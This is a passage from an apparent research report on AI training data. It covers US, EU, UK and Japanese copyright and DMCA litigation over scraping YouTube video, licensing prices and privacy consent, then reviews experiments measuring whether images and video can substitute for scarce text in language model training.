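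Ross lost again in September 2026, in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first American appeals ruling on fair use in AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose.

All three disputes were about text. If courts apply the same reasoning to video, the outcome may depend on what the model is used for. A chatbot trained on a cooking video does not replace the video, but a generator used to make drone shots for sale competes with the people who film them. Courts may rule on image generators first. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) forecast motions during 2026 that could decide *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case about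 images.

### Digital locks

The owners of YouTube videos have mostly sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) rather than for copyright infringement. This is partly because Americans must register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few people register a YouTube video. The DMCA forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work. It allows bypassing a measure that only prevents copying, although it restricts selling tools for that purpose.

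The creators' claims therefore depend largely on whether YouTube's protections control access or copying. NVIDIA argues that they control copying, and that Congress left such measures out of the ban on circumvention so that the public could make fair use of works (Kim, 2026, *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*). Anyone can already watch the videos, which makes it harder for creators to argue that the protections control access. But in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTube creators, a judge treated watching and downloading as separate kinds of access and let the claim proceed, according to Slashdot.

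AI companies have also been sued. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) describes a suit against NVIDIA in which the owners of several YouTube channels cite the leaked messages. Ted Entertainment, one of those owners, has sued seven AI companies in all, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026* (2026). In *Ted Entertainment Inc. v. Snap* (2026), the creators accuse Snap of bypassing YouTube's protections to copy millions of videos.

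| Defendant | Decision in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Udio, sued by Sony over music taken from YouTube | Claim may proceed (April) |
| Snap | Claim may proceed (August) |
| Apple | Claim may proceed (October) |
| ByteDance | Claim may proceed (October) |
| Runway | Claim may proceed (November) |

These decisions are reported in Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026), MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026), MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* and Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. They show only that the legal theory is plausible, because at this stage a judge assumes that the accusations are true. In the Udio case, the judge said the court needed more technical evidence to classify YouTube's measures,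 according to internetcases. Sony was also waiting for an appeals decision that could help settle whether such claims work against scraping at all, according to Whitford's *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* (2026).

Getting past a website's barriers to scraping does not always count as circumvention. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. A New York judge ruled in December 2025 that ignoring this file is not circumvention (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Google also lost the first round of its lawsuit against a company that scrapes its search results, though the judge let it refile (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*). Reddit has had more success against the same company.

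The Reddit ruling left open whether a circumvention claim needs a link to copyright infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) notes that appeals courts disagree on this. If no link is needed, a developer could persuade a court that its training was fair use and still lose because of how it got the files.

### Europe and Japan

The European Union has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Anyone may copy works for this purpose, even commercially, if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. A Hamburg court found that the mining rules covered the dataset of LAION, the non-profit group behind the big public image datasets, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). But the same survey includes a German ruling against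 a developer whose models could reproduce song lyrics.

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court is about Hungarian news articles. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges, wrote in November 2026 that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In the full opinion, Szpunar accepts that training involves copying but finds that it doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably harm their owners (*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

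The opinion does not bind the court. Szpunar also advised the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles. The judgment may therefore leave those questions unanswered. For video, it is unclear whether a platform's general ban on automated access counts as an opt-out for everyone who uploads to it. If it does, the exception covers very little of the stock of video.

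British law allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. The government had planned a broader exception with an opt-out, but dropped it as its preferred option in March 2026. By October it had not said what it would do instead, according to *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons committee that covers the creative industries. *Protect creators' rights* (Phelan), a petition, calls for compulsory disclosure of training data. In its reply, the government promises only to look at best practice.

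Developers can avoid the British rules by training elsewhere. Getty Images dropped the main part of its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the company had trained its image generator in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Getty also argued that the finished model was an illegal copy. The judge disagreed because the model's parameters had never stored the pictures (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). Getty has permission to appeal on that point.

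Japan has one of the most permissive statutes. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone, including companies, copy a work for data analysis or any other purpose that does not involve enjoying what the work expresses. Owners cannot opt out. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The government's guidance gives the example of copying databases sold for analysis. The statute leaves unclear whether a growing market in training licences makes free copying unreasonable.

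| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Main open question for video |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Case by case, under fair use | Whether downloading from YouTube breaks the DMCA |
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Whether a platform's terms count as an opt-out |
| United Kingdom | Commercial training needs permission | What will replace the abandoned plan, and whether an imported model can be an infringing copy |
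| Japan | Allowed unless it unreasonably harms the owner | What counts as unreasonable harm |

Even if a company trained its models in Japan, YouTube could still block the downloads, and the EU's AI Act would require the company to have a policy for respecting opt-outs if it sold general-purpose models in Europe.

### What a licence costs

Most licensing contracts are secret, so the available prices come from press reports. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying online creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage, with higher prices for 4K video and unusual material such as drone shots. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Adobe paid an average of $2.62 a minute, and up to $7.25, for short clips of everyday actions. Reuters reported prices of $100 to $300 an hour for longer films that year. For speech, TechCrunch reported in 2025 that the app Neon paid people 30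 cents a minute for recordings of their phone calls.

| Material | Price per hour | One million hours | One billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators' unpublished footage | $60–240 | $60–240 million | $60–240 billion |
| Clips filmed for Adobe | $157–435 | $157–435 million | $157–435 billion |
| Longer films | $100–300 | $100–300 million | $100–300 billion |
| Phone calls | $18 | $18 million | $18 billion |

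A large training run probably costs about $3 billion in late 2026. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, cost $191 million, and Epoch AI found that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5 times a year:

$191 million × 2.5³ ≈ $3 billion

This assumes that the trend has continued, and it leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

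A million hours of creators' footage would therefore cost 2–8% as much as the training run, which a big lab could easily afford. But at 22 tokens a second, it would add only 79 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text in Qwen3's dataset. A billion hours would add 79 trillion tokens, more than twice that dataset, but would cost 20 to 80 times as much as the training run. That could match the cost of the computing cluster for a run on the scale Epoch AI projected for 2030, which it expected to be hundreds of billions of dollars.

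At these rates, text costs about as much per token as video. Reuters reported a price for text of a tenth of a cent per word, or $800 per million tokens. Video at $1 a minute comes to about $760 per million tokens if each second counts as 22 tokens. The match is probably a coincidence, since buyers of video mostly want to train video generators and do not price it as a substitute for text.

Prices for images suggest that bulk buyers of video could pay much less. Reuters found companies paying $1 to $2 per image, while the stock-image site Freepik licensed most of its 200 million images for 2 to 4 cents each, about 50 times less. A billion images at Freepik's price would cost $20 million to $40 million. With a similar discount on video, a billion hours would cost $1.2 billion to $4.8 billion, close to the cost of one training run. No deal of that size is on record. At that price, the owner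 of an average nine-minute YouTube video would receive between 19 and 74 cents. Finding and paying hundreds of millions of owners could cost more than the licences unless the platforms did this work.

Going without a licence can be expensive too. Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case, the largest known copyright payout in American history according to LexisNexis. For circumvention, the DMCA sets damages at $200 to $2,500 per act. Even the minimum is 5 to 20 times what an average YouTube video would cost to license at $1 to $4 a minute, and for 100 million videos it would come to $20 billion. According to AI Law Wiki, the YouTube creators are seeking up to $150,000 per violation, but that is the maximum for wilful copyright infringement, not circumvention.

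### Privacy and consent

A copyright licence doesn't mean that the people in a video agreed to its use. Zheng and colleagues point out that many uploaders make videos public but intend them for a few friends, and the footage often shows other people in the background. Zheng's team therefore shares its full samples only with researchers who accept strict privacy rules.

Footage of children is a particular problem. In a 2024 article for The Conversation, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst judged that nearly a fifth of random YouTube videos with a visible face probably included someone under 13. The sample had only 250 videos. They warned that a company training on more than the most popular videos is probably breaking an American rule against collecting data from children under 13 without notice. Removing these videos would reduce a developer's footage by at most a fifth,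 but the developer would first have to find them by estimating the ages of the people on screen.

A company needs its users' consent to train on their private photographs, and American regulators have enforced this. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission found that the photo app Ever had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly asking them. The company had to delete the models as well as the pictures. Google Photos stores a large part of the world's saved photos, but Google says it does not use people's private libraries there to train generative models outside that product.

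Even when messages are not encrypted, a company needs more than one person's agreement to use them, because a voice note or group chat contains several people's data.

Hospitals can share scans more freely if they remove whatever identifies the patient. American rules list 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs. Head scans are hard to make anonymous because software can rebuild a face from them. In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic used face-recognition software to match 70 of 84 volunteers (83%) to their brain scans. European law treats health data as a special category and usually requires explicit consent or a specific legal basis such as research.

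Car owners can agree to share their cameras' footage, but the pedestrians in it cannot. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had passed around private and sometimes embarrassing clips from customers' cars. Since 2021, China has required companies to anonymise footage of people outside the car before it leaves the vehicle, for example by blurring their faces. Blurring should do little harm to a model that learns to drive, but it would do more harm to one that needs to read expressions.

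### Does copyright reduce the volume?

Epoch AI, writing about text, thinks copyright is unlikely to reduce the total volume of training data by much. It argues that courts may rule that training is fair use, and that even if they don't, ordinary writers would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work and could rarely afford to sue. Big publishers can sue, but they can also sell licences, as The Atlantic and Vox Media have done. But Epoch AI expects restrictions to fall more heavily on good sources such as books and newspapers.

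Text is scattered over millions of websites, and Common Crawl already gives away a copy of much of it, so a developer loses very little if one publisher refuses permission. Video has no comparable free archive, and a handful of companies hold most video. YouTube can shut out a competitor by changing its software, whatever the courts decide about fair use.

Small creators are also better able to sue than Epoch AI assumed. The YouTube lawsuits are class actions, in which a few channels sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and in NVIDIA's case the leaked messages gave creators evidence they would normally lack.

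The argument may still hold for companies that already have the footage. A court might order them to pay damages years from now, but the *Bartz* settlement shows that a rich developer can treat such a payment as a business expense. Copyright and platform control seem more likely to determine which companies can train on video than how much video anyone trains on.

### The share open to three kinds of developer

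YouTube's 8.8 trillion seconds of video make up 22–59% of the public stock. The share is probably near the top of that range, because the total for other platforms is likely at the low end of its own range. The share Google can train on is somewhat smaller, since its contracts with studios and record labels may exclude some footage and privacy law may exclude more.

A lab that spent as much on video licences as on computing, about $3 billion, could buy 12.5 million to 50 million hours at $1 to $4 a minute, or 0.1–1.2% of public video. With a discount as large as the one for images, it could buy around a billion hours, or 9–24% of public video, but only if a major platform agreed to sell.

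A lab that accepted only free licences would have 0.05–0.12%. The table applies the middle quality estimate of 10% to Google and the free-licence lab, but not to the lab that buys licences, because it can choose what to pay for.

| Developer | Share of public video | Text tokens worth keeping, at 22 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google, using YouTube | Up to 22–59% | Up to 19 trillion |
| Lab with $3 billion for licences, at recent prices | 0.1–1.2% | 1–4 trillion |
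| Lab limited to free licences | 0.05–0.12% | 0.04 trillion |

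## Can images and video take the place of missing text?

Images and video mostly can't replace text for making a model better at language in general. When researchers hold the amount of text fixed and add visual data, the model's error on unseen text barely changes and sometimes rises slightly. Models do learn from visual data how to interpret pictures, how to predict changes in a scene and probably how to reason about space. In one set of experiments, images worked better than text, but those images were pages of scientific documents.

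### Measuring the exchange rate

The conversion rates used so far, such as 22 tokens for a second of video, estimate how much a recording contains. A developer who has run out of text needs to know how much it teaches. To measure this, researchers can train one model on a fixed amount of text and another of the same size on that text plus some visual data, then compare their errors on text that is new to both. If the second model does better, the remaining step is to find how much extra text would have improved the first by the same amount. This gives an exchange rate, r:

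D_effective = D_text + r × D_visual

Suppose a model trained on 100 billion text tokens and 50 billion visual tokens does as well on unseen text as a text-only model trained on 105 billion. The visual tokens replaced 5 billion text tokens, so r is 5/50, or 0.1. At r = 1, a visual token would help the model with text as much as a text token does. At r = 0, no amount of visual data would help with text, and a negative r means visual data makes the model worse at it.

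The value of r depends partly on the tokenizer. A second of video is worth its number of tokens multiplied by r, so if a tokenizer makes twice as many tokens from the same footage, r will be half as large. Only an r of zero stays the same with every tokenizer.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, start from the same sum but then replace it, because a negative r and a lot of visual data could make the effective amount of text less than zero. Their version multiplies instead:

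D_effective = D_text × e^(v × h)

Here h is the visual share of the training mix, and v is positive if visual data helps. For small effects the two formulas agree, with r equal to v times the share of text. The full law adds a term for capacity, since a model has to use the same parameters for everything it learns. A measured r therefore includes both the effect of the visual data and the effect of sharing capacity.

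### The first scaling law for mixed data

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, made the first large study of how different kinds of data interact. They ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code, with models from 8 million to 30 billion parameters. In simplified form, their law for the change in error from mixing two kinds is:

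change in error = A/N^a + B/D^b − C

The first two terms represent competition between the two kinds of data, and they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. C is a fixed benefit from training on both. A small model therefore does worse on a mixture than the separate results would predict, while a large enough model does better. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the term "competition barrier" for the point where the competition and the benefit cancel out.

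This law is the main theoretical reason to expect visual data to become more useful in larger models. But a positive C doesn't show that a model got better at text, because mixing two kinds of data can improve performance on either one. For example, C would also be positive if training on text made a speech model better at speech.

### Adding video to text

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Meta and New York University, is the closest match to the test described above. The researchers trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. Each model used 1.5 billion parameters per token and learned from scratch, so earlier language training could not affect the result. In one mixture, the visual data was uncaptioned video at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame. At that rate, 520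 billion tokens would be about 560,000 hours of footage.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On unseen web pages of the kind used in training, the model trained with video did slightly better than the text-only model. On a different collection, Meta's in-house "Notes", it did slightly worse. If r had been close to 1, both results would have improved about as much as if they had doubled the text.

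Captioned images from the web harmed text prediction more than video did. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this rather than the pictures, because captions are written differently from ordinary web pages. Machine-written captions were less similar to web text than the original captions, by a standard measure, and harmed text prediction more.

Whether training on images as well as text improved a model's text prediction also depended on the model's design. At 10^21 FLOP, a standard model trained on both had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text (lower is better), compared with 13.6 for a text-only model. With a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the model trained on both had a perplexity of 12.3, compared with 12.0 for the text-only model.

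Differences of a few tenths are hard to interpret, because training on pictures without content can also produce them. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), also from Meta, describes models trained on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion tokens of various kinds of pictures. The changes below are relative to training on text alone.

| Pictures added to the text | Change in perplexity |
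|---|---|
| Plain backgrounds in a single colour | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Training on plain backgrounds improved the model's performance on text, while training on real photographs worsened it. A plain blue rectangle can't have taught the model anything about the world, so the improvement must be a side effect of training on two tasks at once. A small gain in text performance from training on video is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful for language from the video.

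The side effect depends on which parameters text and images share. When they shared all of them, even plain backgrounds raised perplexity by 0.272. The improvement of 0.211 appeared when they shared the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, but had separate feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time. This design choice mattered more for text than the choice between video and plain backgrounds.

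Text improves vision much more reliably than visual data improves language. With visual data held at 50 billion tokens, adding up to 200 billion text tokens improved the model's ability to answer questions about images and to generate them. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of captioning data, which trains the model to predict an image's caption, slightly lowered its language scores, and adding image-generation data made little difference to them.

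### An estimate of r from a change in the mix

A set of runs in the same Meta study allows a rough estimate of r. Each run used 1 trillion tokens, and only the split between text and visual data changed. Perplexity rose steeply as text became scarce, but it would have stayed about the same if visual tokens were as good as text.

| Text tokens | Visual tokens | Measured perplexity | Perplexity predicted with r = 0 |
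|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 900 billion | 19.27 | 19.27 |
| 200 billion | 800 billion | 17.51 | 17.51 |
| 300 billion | 700 billion | 16.73 | 16.75 |
| 400 billion | 600 billion | 16.31 | 16.31 |
| 500 billion | 500 billion | 15.98 | 16.01 |
| 600 billion | 400 billion | 15.81 | 15.79 |

The last column comes from a loss curve of the usual shape that ignores the visual tokens completely. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and the curve is:

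loss = 2.588 + 0.370 × (text tokens ÷ 100 billion)^−0.432

A curve with three adjustable numbers will often fit six points well, so the close match is not enough by itself. The exponent is more informative. It is 0.432, not far from the 0.35 or so that is normal for text. An r of 0.1 is unlikely for these images because matching the same results would take an exponent of about 1.25, which means error would have to fall with extra text several times as steeply as it normally does.

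The image collection had about 350 million captioned pictures, or some 90 billion visual tokens, so the runs with the most visual data went through it many times. New pictures might have been worth somewhat more than repeated ones.

### Replacing the pictures with blanks

Most visual training data comes with words, such as captions or the rest of a web page, so a model trained on it may get better at language because of those words rather than the images or video. Together, two studies by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent separate the effect of the words from that of the visual data.

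In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, the largest with 3 billion active parameters. They used 250 billion text tokens in each run and added as many as 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. They then calculated how much computation a model trained on both needs to match the text error of a text-only model.

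| Multimodal tokens for each text token | Compute spent on text | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 104.7% |
| 0.2 | 91.5% | 109.8% |
| 0.3 | 89.9% | 116.9% |

In the bottom row, the mixed model needs 10% less computation for its text, so the added data did help. But it also processes 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token, which brings its total to 1.3 × 89.9%, or 116.9%, of the computation needed with text alone. A developer with plenty of text would do better to train on text alone, but one who has run out might accept the extra computation if the benefit really came from the pictures.

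The second study suggests that the content of the images did not improve the models' performance on text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained each model twice, once with real images and once with every piece of every image replaced by the same blank token. The captions, documents, data order and training length were identical. On plain text, the relative difference in error between the two versions ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%, with the blanks very slightly ahead. Average scores on 15 language tests were also about the same.

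The pictures themselves therefore had an r of about zero. The saving in the first study most likely came from the words that accompanied the pictures, which a developer could have used as ordinary text.

In both studies, the models processed images but only had to predict text, which may have limited what they learned from the images. Tong and colleagues' models did predict images and video, but their text results were no clearer.

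### Spatial reasoning

Training on blank images instead of real ones lowered scores on one group of language tests. Wu and colleagues asked their models text-only questions about positions, routes and arrangements of objects. The largest model scored 44.3% after training on real images and 39.9% after training on blanks. In Blocksworld, where a model has to plan how to stack blocks in a given order, it solved 27.6% of the problems after training on real images and 21.0% after training on blanks.

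The largest blank-image model improved from 20.8% to 39.9% on the spatial tests as its training grew from 25 billion to 325 billion tokens, or about five points for each doubling. If this rate continued, getting the same 4.4-point gain from text would take about 80% more data, or 260 billion more tokens. The images and their captions together came to only 75 billion tokens, so r for spatial reasoning would be above 3.

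This estimate is very rough, because the advantage was only about 1.2 points for the next two smaller models and each figure comes from a single training run. But it shows why one exchange rate can't describe everything. Text about where objects are and how they fit together is a small part of what people write, so a model can get much better at it without a visible change in its average error.

### Training an existing model on video

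A developer short of text would probably start with a finished language model and continue training it on video, which is cheaper than training a new model from scratch. Hwang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, using 64.4 billion visual tokens of uncaptioned YouTube footage. They trained the model to predict the next visual token from the frames so far, and used no text during this stage.

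They then trained it on 3.9 million images with questions and answers. A control model had the same question-and-answer training but skipped the video.

| Test | Original model | Control | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 4 video tests | – | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Average of 10 image tests | – | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Average of 14 text tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
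| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 |

The gains on images and video are substantial, with improvements on all 14 visual tests. The 0.9-point gain on text is much less convincing, because 86% of it comes from GSM8K and BBH, where scores vary a lot between runs. Hwang and colleagues found that two rounds of question-and-answer training from the same starting model could produce BBH scores 11.7 points apart, twice the apparent benefit of video on that test.

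The model trained with video scored 2.5 points lower on text than the original model. Most of the drop was in mathematics and reasoning, and the control's scores show that the question-and-answer stage was enough to cause it. Video may have reduced the drop slightly, but it didn't raise text performance above the original's. No model in the experiment received extra text instead of video, so the experiment can't give a value for r.

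The results suggest that the benefit of video runs out quickly. Nearly all the improvement on images and video came in the first 30% of training, which used about 19.5 billion visual tokens, or 47,000 hours of footage at one frame every five seconds. That is about a quarter of one percent of the footage NVIDIA collected for its first Cosmos models. The other 45 billion tokens changed the average scores by less than half a point. Gains might last longer with a larger model or harder tests.

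Predicting video frames worked at least as well as predicting captions for them. When Hwang and colleagues had the model predict a caption of the next frame instead of the frame itself, its video and image scores were similar and its text score was 1.5 points lower. A developer could therefore save the cost of captioning. Hwang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the order of the frames matters. If shuffled frames worked equally well, the model would be learning from video only what it could have learned from photographs.

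Replacing most of the text with other data is riskier in a model that has to keep its language skills. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter text model on 50 billion more tokens. When 40 billion of those tokens were text, the model's error on text stayed under control. When only 10 billion were text, with 20 billion each of images and audio, the error rose sharply and had not settled by the end of training. A developer who had run out of new text would therefore still need to repeat some of the old text.

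Another drawback of adding visual data late is that the model learns to rely less on images. In one experiment from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, every model received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training, but some had first trained on as many as 800 billion tokens of text. The more text a model started with, the less it relied on the image and the more it relied on the surrounding words when writing a caption.

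### Pages of documents as images

The clearest case of images outperforming text involves scientific papers. Developers usually extract a paper's words and discard its layout, which can scramble equations and tables and lose the figures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, trained models on pictures of the pages instead. As in the video experiment, the models had to predict the next piece of the image.

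They continued training four existing models on the same documents, once as extracted text and once as page images. The text version took about 80 billion tokens and the image version about 20 billion. The table gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions without images.

| Starting model | Before | Trained on extracted text | Trained on page images |
|---|---|---|---|
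| Qwen 3.5 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5 | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 |

Page images outperformed text with all four models while using a quarter as many tokens. By this measure, a visual token was worth more than four text tokens. The advantage was largest for material full of figures, equations and tables, while the two methods did about equally well on pages that were mostly plain text.

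This is good evidence that a model can learn language skills from images. But nearly everything on those pages is writing, or diagrams that explain the writing. The method gets more out of documents that people have already written, and doesn't show that a model could learn the same skills from a holiday video. The method could still add to the usable stock of training data, because it recovers material that text extraction loses. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes another scientific model that uses the same kind of training alongside ordinary text.

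### Why vision needs more data for each parameter

The best balance between model size and data is different for images and text. Tong and colleagues trained models of many sizes at several compute budgets and found the size that worked best for each. They summarised the results as two powers of compute, C:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

For text, the best model size grew as compute to the power a = 0.47, and the best amount of training data as compute to the power b = 0.53, close to the square-root rule for text-only models. For images, a was 0.37 and b was 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best text model is therefore about 3 times as large and trains on 3.4 times as much data, while the best image model is only 2.3 times as large but trains on 4.3 times as much.

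The gap between the data needs of images and text widens as models grow. The ratio of image data to text data that a model needs is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. A single training run will therefore include either too few images or much more text than is efficient.

In mixture-of-experts models, the exponents for data were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, which would reduce the 51-fold gap at 1 trillion parameters to about tenfold.

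Tong and colleagues measured this difference but didn't test its cause. A likely explanation is that images and video are so repetitive that each visual token adds little new information. Language involves a huge number of separate facts and word meanings, which take parameters to store. The mixture-of-experts models fit this explanation, since they used far more of their sub-networks for text than for images, even though the training method encouraged equal use.

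Other studies report different exponents. Khandelwal and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally for both text and images. Wu and colleagues found that model size should grow faster than data for both, but they only measured how well a model predicts the words that accompany an image. Predicting the image itself is a different task, so their figures don't directly contradict Tong's. Until someone repeats the measurement with larger models, the 51-fold gap is best treated as a warning about the direction of the difference, not as a reliable estimate of its size.

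If Tong and colleagues are right, a large supply of video is valuable because models need so much of it to develop good vision. This is no reason to expect video to make up for missing text.

Repeating visual data may also achieve less than experiments with image recognition suggested. In 268 training runs on text, images and audio, Khandelwal and colleagues found that images and audio had little more to teach after about two passes. They describe the value of n passes as:

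value = 1 + R × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/R))

R is the most that repetition can add, measured in passes over new data. In their tests, five passes over 5 billion visual tokens improved the model less than one pass over about 15 billion new ones. The value at n = 5 is therefore below 3, so R is below 2.5 and the value for any number of passes is below 3.5. This supports the factor of three assumed for video and suggests that the factor of ten for image recognition does not apply to models that predict images.

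### If the goal is to predict the physical world

Supporters of training on video reasonably object that error on text is the wrong measure. Tong and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, call text a "lossy compression of reality". A model can be trained on every description of a glass falling off a table and still be bad at predicting where the pieces will land. Developers building a robot or a video generator care about that kind of prediction, so video is their main training data and text is a supplement.

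Their own experiments support this. They gave a model four frames from a small robot's camera and a text instruction to move, and trained it to produce the view that would follow. It could then plan a route by predicting the outcomes of 120 possible sequences of moves and choosing those that ended closest to a target picture. The researchers trained one version on 100 billion tokens of robot navigation data, and others on 50 billion tokens of that data plus 50 billion of other data.

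The model trained on navigation data and ordinary uncaptioned video planned the most accurate routes, better than those of the model trained on twice as much navigation data. Adding captioned images or even plain text also helped more than adding robot recordings. In another test, with 200 billion tokens in total, raising the share of navigation data above about 1% brought almost no improvement. General video had already taught the model most of what it needed to know about how a view changes as a camera moves.

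Meta's V-JEPA 2, a video model from 2025, shows the same pattern with real robot arms. Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Robot recordings are scarce and expensive, so replacing most of them with internet video is a large practical benefit.

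These tasks are modest. The navigation model planned two seconds ahead, and V-JEPA 2 moved things like cups and boxes. Both results show that video teaches something useful that text had not supplied, though neither shows that a model trained on video understands physics in general. When video is used to teach what text did not, the estimates of how much video exists matter directly, without being multiplied by a small r.

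Similar transfer occurs within vision. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of the same questions plus 80 billion tokens of general data. All the mixed models outperformed the first, including the one whose extra data was unlabelled video. Developers therefore have a reason to want video even if text never runs short.

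### Whether larger models would be different

All the recent experiments used small models by commercial standards.

| Study | Largest model in the comparison | Training data | Effect on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 1.5 billion active parameters | 520 billion text and 520 billion visual tokens | Slightly better on web pages, slightly worse on notes |
| Wu and colleagues, first study | 3 billion active | 250 billion text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens | 5–17% more compute for the same error |
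| Wu and colleagues, blank images | 3 billion active | 250 billion text and 75 billion multimodal tokens | No measurable difference |
| Hwang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 64 billion visual tokens added to a finished model | 0.9 points better than the control, within normal variation |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 8.3 billion in total | Up to 150 billion tokens | Images interfere with text, audio hardly does |

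The largest training run in the blank-image study used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A run on all human-written text would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 8 million times as much, so nobody can be confident that the study's result would hold at that scale.

Interference should decrease as models grow, because a larger model has room for both kinds of data. Both Aghajanyan's law and Khandelwal's include a penalty that shrinks as parameters increase. But removing the penalty only brings r up to zero. For images to replace text, r has to rise well above zero, and the blank-image study found no sign of this across models spanning a 40-fold range in parameters.

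Spatial reasoning is the best candidate for a benefit from multimodal data that grows with model size. In Wu and colleagues' first study, the benefit on two written spatial tasks was marginal in the smallest models and grew considerably as model size increased to 3 billion parameters. If other abilities follow this pattern, the benefit would not show up in experiments on small models.

Settling the question would require training two frontier models on the same text, one with images and video and one without. The big developers may have run smaller versions of this comparison, since many of their models now train on several kinds of data from the start. But they treat their data mixtures as trade secrets, as Khandelwal and colleagues point out, so outsiders have only the small experiments to rely on.

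## How many years of growth would the extra data allow?

On middle estimates, adding all public video would let training datasets keep growing for about five months longer than text alone would. The most pessimistic inputs give a few extra days, and the most optimistic give nearly five years. These figures assume that a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text. If video teaches a model nothing about language, it won't extend how long text ability can keep improving, but there is enough usable video to keep improving visual ability for roughly another three to six years.

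### How much of the stock current models use

The largest text dataset whose size a developer has published is still the one for Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, with 36 trillion tokens. In 2026, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* trained on 33 trillion. Each of these datasets is about a third of the 100 trillion tokens of text worth keeping. DeepSeek's corpus has just over 32 trillion tokens, so the company has hardly begun to repeat text in training.

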